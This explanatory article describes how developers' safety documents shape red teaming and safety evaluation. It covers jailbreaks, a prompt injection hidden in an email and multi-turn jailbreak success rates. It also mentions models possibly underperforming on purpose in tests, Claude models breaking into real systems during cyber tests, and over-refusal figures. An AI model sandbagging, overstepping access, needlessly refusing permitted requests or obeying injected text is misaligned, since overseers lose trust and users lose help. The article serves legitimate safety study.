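# What AI developers' safety documents say about large language models, and how they shaped red teaming

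## The safety documents developers publish, and what red teaming is

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to answer questions, write prose and code, and carry on a conversation. OpenAI (the GPT models behind ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Meta (Llama) make the best-known models. These companies also publish safety documents that describe what customers may not do with a model, how the model should behave, which dangerous abilities the developer watches for, and what tests before release found. In one kind of test, called red teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and try to make the model fail, so that the developer learns of faults before someone with worse intentions does.

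Much of this publishing began with voluntary promises. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had agreed to a G7 code of conduct that committed it to report publicly on advanced systems' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised much the same and also pledged to be open about its risk assessments and their outcomes.

### Four kinds of document

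A usage policy is a set of rules for customers. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that Anthropic's policy covers child safety, election integrity and cybersecurity, among other things, and gives more detailed guidance for fields such as healthcare and finance. Most of the duties fall on the user, and the company enforces them. It may warn an account holder, close the account or, in a narrow set of cases, stop Claude from answering at all. To test the policy, Anthropic asks outside specialists in areas such as terrorism, child safety and mental health what worries them, then puts difficult prompts to its models. It uses the findings to revise the policy.

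A behaviour specification is about the model, not the customer. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec. Anthropic's is Claude's Constitution, which sets out "the kind of entity we want Claude to be", in the words of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, and the principles the company hopes Claude's behaviour will follow. Anthropic probably can't guarantee that it will, since nobody writes a trained model's behaviour line by line. The Roadmap contains firmer commitments. As of May 2026, Anthropic was aiming by 1 October to have a systematic check of its training data against the Constitution, and to run "alignment assessments", which look for departures from the Constitution in Claude's patterns of behaviour. It also committed to publishing the findings.

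A system card accompanies a particular model and reports its risks, safety tests and safeguards. Google uses the older name, model card, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page describes it as a "simple, structured" overview of how the company designed and evaluated a model. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says a card should provide information on known limitations, approaches to mitigation, and safety performance, but it does not promise that the performance will be good.

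A safety framework is a developer's plan for models that do not exist yet. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, covers severe risks from the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Google names levels of capability at which a model would need extra protection, and says what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is its Preparedness Framework. The format is settled enough that METR (2025), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, put a template into the public domain, with headings for risk assessment, evaluation standards, monitoring after release and a report on each model.

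A safety framework may not bind a company firmly, because the developer writes it, largely judges its own models against it, and can rewrite it. Anthropic's Roadmap, a companion to its Responsible Scaling Policy, carries a notice that it is subject to change. On 5 May 2026 Anthropic moved one security target from mid-May to the end of September and dropped the idea of setting a new goal on data retention. It logged both changes publicly with its reasons, so outsiders can at least see the slippage. It also committed to keeping its protections at least as rigorous as they were, but declined to guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

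### How the system card grew

The system card grew out of a proposal about fairness. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, suggested that developers attach a short document to each trained model, giving its intended uses and its measured performance for different groups of people. The concern was that a model could work well on average but badly for some groups, as when an image classifier makes more errors on darker skin. In 2022 Meta extended the idea from single models to whole products by introducing system cards. The first, for Instagram's feed, explained how several models together decide which posts a person sees.

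OpenAI drew on both ideas for the card it published with GPT-4 in March 2023, but put more emphasis on danger than 2019-style cards, which told readers where a model was inaccurate. Much of the GPT-4 card concerns what the model might help someone do, from writing disinformation to seeking out weapons material, and it reports what happened when people tried to misuse the model. Part of the evidence came from outside experts whom OpenAI had recruited by field.

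Google's model cards lacked detail for longer. In April 2025, Fortune reported that an AI governance expert had called the new card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager". A company spokesperson said Google would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". By November 2025, Google was publishing a separate report for Gemini 3 Pro under its safety framework, alongside the model card.

The documents for Gemini 4 Argon are much longer. Google DeepMind lists the model's card as last updated on 13 October 2026, the day the company also published a post about the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says in his newsletter, thezvi, that the card is 14 pages long and the accompanying safety report 217. According to his summary, the card covers training data, hardware, intended uses, known limitations and benchmark results,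 and briefly reports safety scores. It says little about red teaming except that the results "satisfied required launch thresholds".

The contents pages of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) indicate what fills the other two hundred pages. The assessment of misuse, which covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, runs from page 21 to page 54. Tests of the safeguards against misuse take up pages 55 to 62. The next part, which continues past page 90, covers loss of control, the risk that a model acts against its developer's wishes. According to Mowshowitz, three of the assessments are new to Google's reporting: how far the company has automated its own AI research, how large the risk of losing control is, and how the model tends to behave. Mowshowitz welcomed the report's length but complained that he often had no way to tell what a score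 meant.

### Agents, safeguards and two kinds of attack

A few terms recur in all of these documents, and it is easiest to meet them in harmless settings.

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or email. If someone asks it to book a table for four on Friday, it can read the calendar, open the restaurant's website and fill in the form. Its mistakes can therefore include wrong actions, such as booking the wrong night, as well as the bad text a chatbot might produce.

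A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests. Another example is a banner that pointed Claude's users to an authoritative source of voting information. Anthropic added it before the 2024 US election, after working with a research group, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, to learn when Claude might give voters outdated information. Classifiers are also safeguards. A classifier is a separate program (at Anthropic, often another copy of Claude) that checks conversations for one type of violation. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to generate spam, Anthropic can insert extra instructions that steer Claude's reply.

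A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should prevent. For example, a model that tutors maths may be meant to give hints but not full solutions. If a pupil asks it for a short play in which a teacher reads the solution aloud, and the model includes the solution, the pupil's request is a jailbreak.

Prompt injection works through material that the model reads on the user's behalf. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) opens with an agent that summarises a person's latest emails. If one of those emails contains white-on-white text telling any AI that reads it to finish by recommending a certain pizzeria, and the summary ends with that recommendation, the injection has worked. The person who asked for the summary did nothing wrong and may never find out. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the developer can close their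 account, but doing so after a prompt injection would punish the victim.

### What counts as red teaming

Red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs take an adversary's view to find flaws in a system. The name comes from military exercises, where a red team plays the enemy. Red teaming differs from other testing in that the tester adapts. If the model refuses a request, the tester rewords it, splits it into innocent-looking parts, or builds up to it over ten turns. Programs can do this too. Google uses what it calls automated red teaming, in which its Gemini team continually attacks the model in realistic ways, and credits the technique with much better protection against prompt injection. Anthropic runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find worrying jailbreaks. The Roadmap sets a target of January 2027 for an internal method, probably heavily automated, that outperforms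 the hundreds of bounty participants combined.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, whether or not its safeguards would allow it. Before Anthropic launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it found in evaluations that the tool could help people produce and spread spam. Finding this did not require breaking a safeguard. Anthropic responded by building safeguards, including an option to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

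A fixed benchmark is a set of questions that stays the same from one model to the next. This helps with comparison, because if two models face identical prompts under identical conditions, a difference in their scores is evidence of a difference between the models. But testers cannot use a fixed list to follow up a partly successful attack, and the list becomes less useful once developers have trained against similar questions. In the Argon report, Google lists "static evaluations" of chemical and biological knowledge as an addition to its main assessment, which seems about the right role for them.

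Monitoring after release covers real users, so it can reveal misuse that no tester thought of. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for each account, because some abuse is visible only in bulk. For example, ten thousand flattering comments about a politician from one account look like an influence operation. A red team that works one conversation at a time would probably miss this pattern. The drawback of monitoring is that it detects misuse only after it has begun.

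Developers do not use these words consistently. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, for example, produces some work that Anthropic calls "capability evaluations". *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI's report on two models that sort content by policy, has separate sections for disallowed content and jailbreaks, so readers can tell ordinary requests from attacks. Where the headings are less helpful, it is safer to go by what the testers did than by what the developer called it.

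### Goals, prohibited uses and thresholds

The statements in these documents are of different kinds, and a test that suits one kind can be worthless for another.

A single output can't show whether a model meets the goal "Do not deceive users", because a false statement may be an honest mistake and a true one may mislead. The tester has to know what information the model had and look for a tendency across many situations. Political even-handedness is also hard to judge from one answer, so Anthropic gives Claude pairs of prompts from opposing viewpoints and scores each pair of answers for factuality, comprehensiveness, equivalence and consistency. Anthropic also plans to check whether its alignment assessments can detect faults by trying its methods on models it has deliberately made misaligned.

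Creating malware is a prohibited use, and a tester can check each output against that rule. The tester asks for malicious code, first openly and then in disguise, and counts how often the model supplies it. The tester also needs requests that resemble forbidden ones but that the policy allows, because a model that refused every question about computer security would get a perfect score on the first test and be useless to people who defend networks. Anthropic's tests of compliance with its usage policy accordingly include clear violations, ambiguous contexts and long conversations. Anthropic's own models grade the replies, and human reviewers check the grading.

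A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in a safety framework, that triggers extra safeguards. A refusal is not evidence that a model is below a threshold, because the model may have been able to help. Testers therefore try to draw out the model's best performance, which developers call elicitation. They also have to consider that a model may recognise the test and underperform on purpose, and Google's Argon report has a separate heading for this possibility.

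Before any of that, somebody must decide which abilities matter, using a threat model, which describes who could cause a harm, by what steps, and to whom. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google built its threat models for weapons of mass destruction from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement. It looked for scenarios in which the model could give an attacker meaningful uplift, meaning ability beyond what existing tools provide. Google acknowledged that its estimates of harm were highly uncertain because it lacked historical data, and it used them mainly to rank the scenarios.

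With foundations like these, a threshold test rarely gives a clear yes or no. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the Argon report, Google "cannot rule out" that the model, without mitigations, approaches several of its thresholds, and it added protections on that basis. This seems to me the right rule for severe harms, but safety then depends on the protections, and a capability evaluation provides no evidence about whether they will hold. Google needed the jailbreak tests in the eight pages on safeguards to assess that.

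## How a published risk becomes a red-team assignment

Before testers can act on a usage policy that prohibits fraud, for example, someone has to decide which frauds matter, who would attempt them, who should play the fraudster, which version of the model that person gets, and what would count as success. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI makes these decisions when it brings in outside testers. People who work on these campaigns wrote the white paper, so it is better evidence of how OpenAI intends to run them than of how well they work.

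### Choosing the risks

OpenAI's staff make the first choice of what to test, because they have seen the early results and know where the new model is likely to be stronger than the last one. Ahmad and colleagues list four considerations: where staff expect new abilities, where earlier models had problems under the content policy, how people will probably use the product, and any relevant context (an approaching election, for example). Only the second refers to a policy. Outside testers can then narrow or expand the range of what is tested.

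For each area, staff try to write down a threat model, which at its shortest is an answer to the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" In the fraud example, one answer might be that a criminal who speaks no Danish uses the model to write convincing bank messages to Danish pensioners. Testers should then prompt the model for messages in Danish, and someone who knows how Danish banks write should judge the replies. If the worry were a clerk who forges invoices, the same line of the usage policy would need different tests.

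The white paper also lists "motivating questions" for each area, which OpenAI expects the testers to help shape. Some are shortened below, each with the kind of evidence that would probably answer it.

| Area of testing | Motivating question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural sciences | Does the model make risky work faster, cheaper, more accurate or possible with less expertise? | A comparison with existing tools |
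| Cybersecurity | Can people use the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities, or to write phishing messages aimed at one person? | Attempts at the task itself |
| Bias and fairness | Does the model show bias by race, religion or politics, for example in hiring or lending? | Many matched pairs of answers |
| Privacy | Can the model produce private information or help someone find it? | Attempts to get details about particular people |
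| Medicine and law | Is the model overconfident, and does it invent citations? | Checks by a doctor or lawyer |
| Tool use | Where does browsing or running code add risk, as when the model can make purchases? | Whole tasks in a working environment |
| Violence and self-harm | Does the model refuse to support violence or enable self-harm? | Individual answers |

The wording of the question determines what counts as a finding. In the natural sciences, the question is what the model adds to existing sources, so a tester who gets a correct answer that is also in every textbook has found very little. Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an association of AI developers, recommends the same comparison for many risks, with web search as the baseline. It makes an exception for bias, where it may matter more whether a system is biased at all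 than whether it is more biased than the alternatives. Unlike the others in the table, the self-harm question is about refusal, so a model that ended every conversation about suicide would pass.

OpenAI had faced the same choices two years earlier with GPT-4. It began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50. The *GPT-4 System Card* says OpenAI picked the areas mainly because people had already seen certain risks in language models and other AI systems, and because users were showing more interest in certain fields. The experts' fields included fairness, disinformation, chemistry, cybersecurity, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI then chose individuals for their research or experience in those fields.

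Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering, was one of GPT-4's red teamers. The Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023) reports that the testing lasted six months and that White got GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. The main argument for recruiting red teamers by field is that a layperson could have typed the same request but probably couldn't have told whether the answer was any good.

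But such a panel finds what its members know how to look for. OpenAI acknowledged that the participants tended to have advanced degrees or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this likely affected how they interpreted risks and probed the model's politics and values. It added that how it recruited them probably favoured risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

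This process can be circular. Once researchers have written about a risk, it becomes a "prior observed risk". A developer recruits those researchers, they find more of it, and the next developer reads their findings. A risk that researchers haven't written about, such as fraud against Danish pensioners, might never enter the cycle. Choosing areas by user interest helps somewhat, but only for things that many users already do.

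### Testers, access and instructions

The right mix of testers depends on the product. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, misleading pictures and biased representation mattered more. Accents and languages also mattered for GPT-4o because it can hold a spoken conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries took part, speaking a total of 45 languages.

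The testers worked in four phases between early March and late June 2024. In the first, 10 people tested an early version of the model in single exchanges. In the second, 30 people tested a version that had early safeguards and could also take images. In the third, 65 people held longer conversations with a version that had better safeguards. In the fourth, 65 people talked to near-final versions in real time through the iPhone app. OpenAI could therefore use findings from earlier phases to improve the safeguards that later testers would attack.

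The meaning of a finding depends on which version of the model the tester used. A fraudulent bank message from a model with no safeguards shows OpenAI what criminals could do if every safeguard failed, while the same message from the finished product shows what they can do today. Ahmad and colleagues compare several levels of access and find a disadvantage in each. A model without safeguards can reveal abilities early enough to influence training, but it is often awkward to use and may seem less able than it is. The experts who tested GPT-4 had this trouble with the base model, which had learned only to predict text, so OpenAI gave them an early version that followed instructions. A nearly finished model is closer to what customers will get, but may still lack the public product's monitoring and account closures. Testing after release includes all these protections, but users already have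 the model by then.

Developers often let outside organisations that assess dangerous capabilities see only the model's replies. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call this black-box access. With grey-box access, evaluators can also see some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access lets them see all the internals and retrain the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue that deeper access reduces false negatives, which are dangerous abilities that evaluators miss. They also want evaluators to have more information and time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, a team can run its existing tests but has little chance to redesign one that doesn't work.

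On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a team from METR "employee-like access", and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic reasons that it can't publish all the relevant evidence, because some would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive, but that outsiders can inspect it and report their conclusions.

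More access also creates risks. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards, and that a misconfigured test environment at a third party let them reach the internet. A developer that removes safeguards for a test therefore has to make sure the test environment prevents the harm those safeguards would have prevented.

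Once testers have access, OpenAI gives them instructions that usually describe the model and its known limitations, the existing safeguards, the priority risks and how to record results. Testers doing exploratory work can try what they like, while those doing structured work may be given the domain, the threat model and the reporting format in advance. For the Danish fraud, a structured assignment might be to obtain a bank message that a pensioner would believe, using only an amateur criminal's skills. Structured assignments make it easier to compare testers and models, but a tester who sticks to one won't find a risk that nobody listed.

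The interface also affects what testers can do. They can send prompts in bulk through an API or use the ordinary app to see what a customer sees. OpenAI has also built a tool that shows several replies side by side, so that a tester can spot a bad reply among good ones.

A typical record has the prompt and reply (or the whole conversation), the type of risk, a severity rating, and notes on how the tester chose the rating. Without the notes, nobody at OpenAI can tell whether two testers who both wrote "high" meant the same thing.

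### When a finding fits no policy

After a campaign, OpenAI's staff review the records to see whether an existing policy covers each example and, if so, whether the reply violates it. They consult the usage policies, the Model Spec, and the categories in OpenAI's Moderation API, a service that classifies harmful content. If no policy applies, they must decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. A document can therefore affect how staff judge a finding even if they didn't use it to choose the test, and a finding can lead them to change the document.

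GPT-4o's voice is the clearest example of testing that uncovered a new problem. OpenAI already knew from an earlier product, Voice Engine, that a model with a human-sounding voice could help people impersonate others. While testing GPT-4o, red teamers found that on rare occasions the model replied in an imitation of the user's own voice without being asked. A new rule for customers would not have helped, since the customer had done nothing wrong.

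OpenAI responded by training the model on examples that used only preset voices, recorded with actors, and by building a classifier that checks the audio as the model speaks and blocks it if the voice doesn't match the chosen preset. OpenAI then tested the classifier on samples that included other preset voices, a range of human voices, and clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt. The classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about one alarm in 25 was false in English and one in 20 in other languages.

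OpenAI judged the remaining risk to be minimal. That judgment is plausible, but it rests on OpenAI's own samples. The model still has the underlying fault, and OpenAI is relying on the classifier to end the conversation when the fault appears. OpenAI also warned that the system might cut off more non-English conversations than necessary, which would burden people who did nothing to cause the problem.

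### Turning findings into repeatable tests

Human red teaming is slow and expensive, and a developer may change the model soon after testing ends. OpenAI therefore tries to turn testers' prompts into repeatable tests. For DALL-E 3, testers had found gaps involving misleading images, self-harm imagery and jailbreaks for sexual content. OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like theirs, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused each forbidden prompt or rewritten it well enough.

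Sometimes a finding leads to a new line of research. GPT-4's testers noticed that the model could read and write Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. OpenAI then studied whether one model could encrypt a message that another could decrypt.

OpenAI could also reuse older tests for GPT-4o by having a program read written prompts aloud to the model. This saved a lot of work, but OpenAI acknowledged that synthetic speech might not represent real use, which includes background noise, varied intonation and people talking over the user.

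Anthropic has also been trying to automate the search for new attacks. One of its goals was for an automated system to match or beat its bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists that goal as completed on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early, after the company compared such a system with the bounties it had run against its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, and the comparison covers one type of safeguard for one risk. Still, if the result holds up, developers may soon need human testers less for finding jailbreaks than for deciding which risks to look for.

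### Attack success rate

The usual score for a repeatable test is the attack success rate. This is either the share of attacks that produce the prohibited result or the share of targets for which at least one of a set number of attacks succeeds. The two versions can give very different numbers for the same model.

Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. The attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

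1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attack attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^15, or about 26%. So one developer could report a 2% success rate per attempt and another could report 26% over 15 attempts for equally robust models. An attacker's chance of at least one success would exceed 50% at the 35th attempt and reach about 87% by the 100th.

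Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the chance of success. Suppose the success rate is 2% because the model always complies with two prompts out of every hundred and always refuses the rest. Someone who picks one prompt at random and sends it 15 times still has only a 2% chance of succeeding. But an attacker may learn from each refusal. If the chance of success starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point with every attempt, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is about 76%. The developer may also learn from the attempts, and could close the account after the fifth.

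The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model may answer a question about making an explosive device differently from one about homemade fireworks, even when both probe for the same dangerous information. A test with only one wording per risk can therefore miss a weakness that an attacker would find by rephrasing.

An attack's success also depends heavily on who is attacking. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), people attacked defended models over several turns of conversation, trying to elicit 240 harmful behaviours listed in a public test set. They succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences for which automated, single-turn attacks had reported success rates below 10%.

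Adaptive attacks still worked on the commercial models that Cisco tested in 2026. *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes tests of 15 models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks. The success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% over several turns. Anthropic's Claude models did best on single prompts, with attack success rates in the low single digits, but those rates rose to between 11% and 16% once attackers could adapt.

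All three of Amazon's Nova models had lower rates over multiple turns than on single prompts. This shouldn't happen if further turns were just independent attempts at the same requests. Perhaps the Nova models became more cautious as a conversation developed, or the two sets of requests differed in difficulty. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate, at about 8%, but its single-prompt rate was relatively high, so a buyer who relied on single-prompt scores would have ranked it well below Claude.

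When Cisco's testers turned on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell from 88% to roughly half that, a bigger change than the difference between many of the models. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the model's settings, the number of attempts, and some description of the attacker.

### Over-refusal

An attack success rate does not measure over-refusal, in which a model refuses a request that the developer's policy allows. Testers measure over-refusal separately, using legitimate requests that look suspicious.

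In the GPT-4o tests, the model avoided unsafe replies to text prompts 95% of the time, but avoided over-refusal only 81% of the time. The audio figures were almost the same, at 93% and 82%. The safety score alone would have made the model look better than the two scores do together. Test sets of this kind usually contain borderline requests, so the over-refusal figures don't measure how often the model turned away ordinary users.

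Training can reduce both wrongful answers and wrongful refusals. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to refuse to identify a person from their voice, but to answer when the words revealed the source, as with a famous Abraham Lincoln quote. Between the early and released versions, correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%, and correct answers to permitted requests rose from 70% to 83%. The released model still wrongly refused about one permitted request in six.

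### Anthropic's case against single prompts and refusal rates

By late 2026 Anthropic was arguing that the field's standard measures could mislead even the people who ran them. Its *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, opens by pointing out that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means only that it scored better on tests somebody built. The company wants such tests to measure how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm, and how severe the harm would be.

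A refusal rate is a poor measure of how safely a model responds. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company on suicide and self-harm: "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure." The person may need sympathy and directions to human help. By this standard, a model that failed the user would still pass the self-harm question in OpenAI's 2024 table, though OpenAI said that testers should reshape its questions. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants a model to help with the legitimate part of a request and withhold the operational details that would enable harm.

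Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for researchers applying for its grants, gives the same advice in more general terms. A test should define precisely what counts as a pass or a fail, and treat both harm and over-refusal as failures.

Tests that use single prompts can miss harmful requests because people often extract harmful material gradually. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's example of a romance scam, in which the user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question might look harmless, but together they can reveal a plan to target vulnerable people.

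Anthropic's remedy is to have one AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says, so that each conversation can develop differently. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point. This is closer to how a scammer behaves than a fixed list of questions is, but, as with repeated attempts, a longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of being inappropriate, a model would fail about 5% of five-reply conversations and 18% of twenty-reply ones. Even if two developers follow this advice, their scores aren't comparable unless their conversations are of similar length. A simulated user may also be less cunning or patient than a real criminal.

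Anthropic's other recommendations are about the design and reporting of tests:

- Define the question before testing, and separate observing how a model behaves from finding out whether a particular change caused the behaviour.
- Involve both measurement specialists and people who know the subject, such as psychologists or biologists.
- Use new and varied questions, because a model may have seen old ones in training.
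- Run risky tests in controlled environments with live monitoring.
- Check AI graders against human experts, report statistical uncertainty, and document the settings so that others can repeat the test.

The advice on graders is probably the hardest to follow. Developers use AI models to grade conversations because there are too many for people to read. But a grader may mark a reply as safe because it contains a warning, even if it also contains harmful information. Graders can also favour longer answers or models from their own company. Human checks on a sample would catch some of these errors if the sample includes conversations the grader passed.

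Reporting uncertainty takes little effort by comparison, and it would prevent many false claims of progress. Suppose attackers succeed on 15 of 500 prompts with an old model and 10 of 500 with a new one. The measured rate has fallen by a third, from 3% to 2%, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

### The decision to release

Anthropic says its safety evaluations help it decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to include, and what the next round of training should address. But no formula converts findings into a decision. Ahmad and colleagues list the steps of a red-teaming campaign, ending with the creation of evaluations, and say that red teaming also needs "externally specified thresholds" and ways to hold people accountable for the risks they discover.

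OpenAI has used red-team findings in several ways. Testers of its DALL-E systems found visual synonyms that got sexually explicit images past the existing defences, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before deployment. It released GPT-4o with a known fault and a classifier to contain it. During the limited trial of the voice feature, it also instructed the model not to sing at all, as a precaution over copyright. It released GPT-4 after reducing the risk in many areas, while stating that many risks remained. These decisions may all have been reasonable, but OpenAI itself decided how much remaining risk was acceptable.

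### Signs that a document shaped a test

When a developer tests for something that a policy prohibits, the policy sometimes led to the test, but the strength of the evidence for this varies.

The best evidence that a document shaped a red-teaming exercise is the developer's stated reason for it. In February 2026, Anthropic's Roadmap named chemical and biological weapons classifiers as the subject of its red-teaming goal, and when the company finished the comparison with its bug bounties, it recorded the work as completing that goal. The form of the test is hard to explain otherwise. A stated reason can also show that a document was not the main cause. OpenAI said it chose the areas of expertise for GPT-4's red teaming largely from known risks and user interest, and Anthropic said in November that it had hardened its test environments in response to its own incidents. Companies write these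 explanations themselves, sometimes afterward, so the explanations may make the process sound more orderly than it was.

The next best evidence that a policy shaped testing is a test plan that uses the policy's own categories. Alongside the expert red team, OpenAI built automated tests for GPT-4 around categories prohibited by its content policy, including hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice. The test designers evidently worked from the policy. It is less clear that the policy was the reason for testing, because hate speech would be on almost anyone's list of harms, and the policy and the tests may both have come from such a list. An unusual distinction is stronger evidence, because two teams would be unlikely to arrive at it separately. For example, OpenAI's rule for GPT-4o was to refuse to guess a speaker's intelligence from their voice but to give a hedged answer about their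 accent, and OpenAI scored the model on exactly that distinction.

Timing alone is the weakest evidence. Business Standard's headline linked stronger internal testing to growing scrutiny of AI companies, but the article also attributes the change to models that now use tools and carry out longer tasks. Scrutiny and capabilities increased together in 2026, so we can't tell from the order of events which mattered more. Anthropic's October announcement about METR raises a similar problem. It came a month after the company committed to stronger outside assessment, and shortly after it signed a White House accord that pledged companies to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic mentions both promises, but it had been working with METR on reviews of its risk reports over the previous year, so at least part of the arrangement is older than either promise.

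## Rules of conduct and prohibited content

Developers began testing chatbots for harms that social media companies already moderated: hate, threats, pornography, child sexual abuse, help with crime, and fraud. Every major developer prohibits most of these, and several publish percentages to show how well a new model complies. These percentages are hard to compare because the rules and the tests differ.

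### What five developers prohibit

The table below compares the rules in OpenAI's Usage Policies (October 2025) and Model Spec (December 2025), Anthropic's Usage Policy (September 2025) and Constitution (January 2026), Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy (December 2024), Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4 (April 2025), and xAI's Acceptable Use Policy (January 2025). The xAI column also draws on the instructions the company published for its Grok 4.1 model in late 2025. Companies revise these rules often, so other editions may differ.

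| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Bans harassment and hate-based violence; model should avoid hateful content about protected groups | Bans inciting hatred and promoting discrimination | Bans hate speech | Bans harassment and unlawful discrimination | No separate ban; Grok may produce offensive content by default |
| Violence | Bans threats, terrorism and violence; model should limit extreme gore | Bans incitement and support for violent extremism | Bans incitement and support for violent extremism | Bans violence, terrorism and incitement | Bans promoting serious harm to human life |
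| Adult sexual content | Bans non-consensual content; model should limit erotica to suitable contexts | Bans sexually explicit content | Bans content made for pornography or sexual gratification | No general ban; bans sexual solicitation and sexual violence | Bans pornographic likenesses of people; Grok otherwise unrestricted by default |
| Child safety | Bans sexual exploitation, grooming and exposing minors to unsuitable content | Bans sexual exploitation; an absolute limit for Claude | Bans sexual abuse and exploitation | Bans exploitation, and failure to report abuse material | Bans sexualising or exploiting children |
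| Illicit advice | Bans use for illicit activities, goods or services | Bans use for illegal goods, services and trafficking | Bans help with illegal acts, such as making illegal drugs | Bans use for crime, illegal drugs and illegal weapons | Bans illegal use; Grok should refuse clearly criminal requests |
| Deception | Bans fraud, scams and impersonation; model should not lie | Bans fraud, impersonation and misinformation; Claude should not tell even white lies | Bans fraud, undisclosed impersonation and some misinformation | Bans fraud, disinformation and passing off output as human | Bans fraud and scams |

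The companies agree on child exploitation and fraud, and disagree most about adult sexual content. Anthropic prohibits erotic stories about adults, and Google prohibits them if their purpose is sexual gratification. Whether OpenAI allows them depends on the context. Meta's Llama 4 policy has no general rule against them, and xAI told Grok that it had no restrictions on such content unless another instruction imposed one. A tester would therefore need different criteria for judging the responses of nearly every company's model.

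Google also has an unusual health rule, which Mowshowitz highlights in thezvi. It bans medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus but allows advice consistent with it. Testing this rule requires knowing the consensus, unlike checking for offensive words.

The usage policies prohibit customers from deceiving other people, and OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's Constitution also prohibit the model from deceiving its own user. A tester can check the first rule by asking the model for help with a scam, but cannot tell from a single reply whether the model is honest with its user.

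The lists of harms partly reflect judgements about which abuses are likely and how far they could spread. When Anthropic writes its rules, it considers the likelihood and scale of misuse and five kinds of harm: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and harm to individual autonomy. It describes this as a way of thinking about policy, not a formal grading system. Reasonable people could use it and still reach different rules on erotica.

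### Early goals and the tests they produced

Google based the safety objectives for LaMDA, a conversational model that predates ChatGPT, on its AI Principles. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) lists content the model was supposed to avoid, including dangerous advice, slurs, violent content meant to shock, and harmful misinformation. Crowdworkers held about 8,000 conversations with the model, totaling 48,000 turns. They chatted naturally, raised sensitive topics, or deliberately tried to make it violate the objectives.

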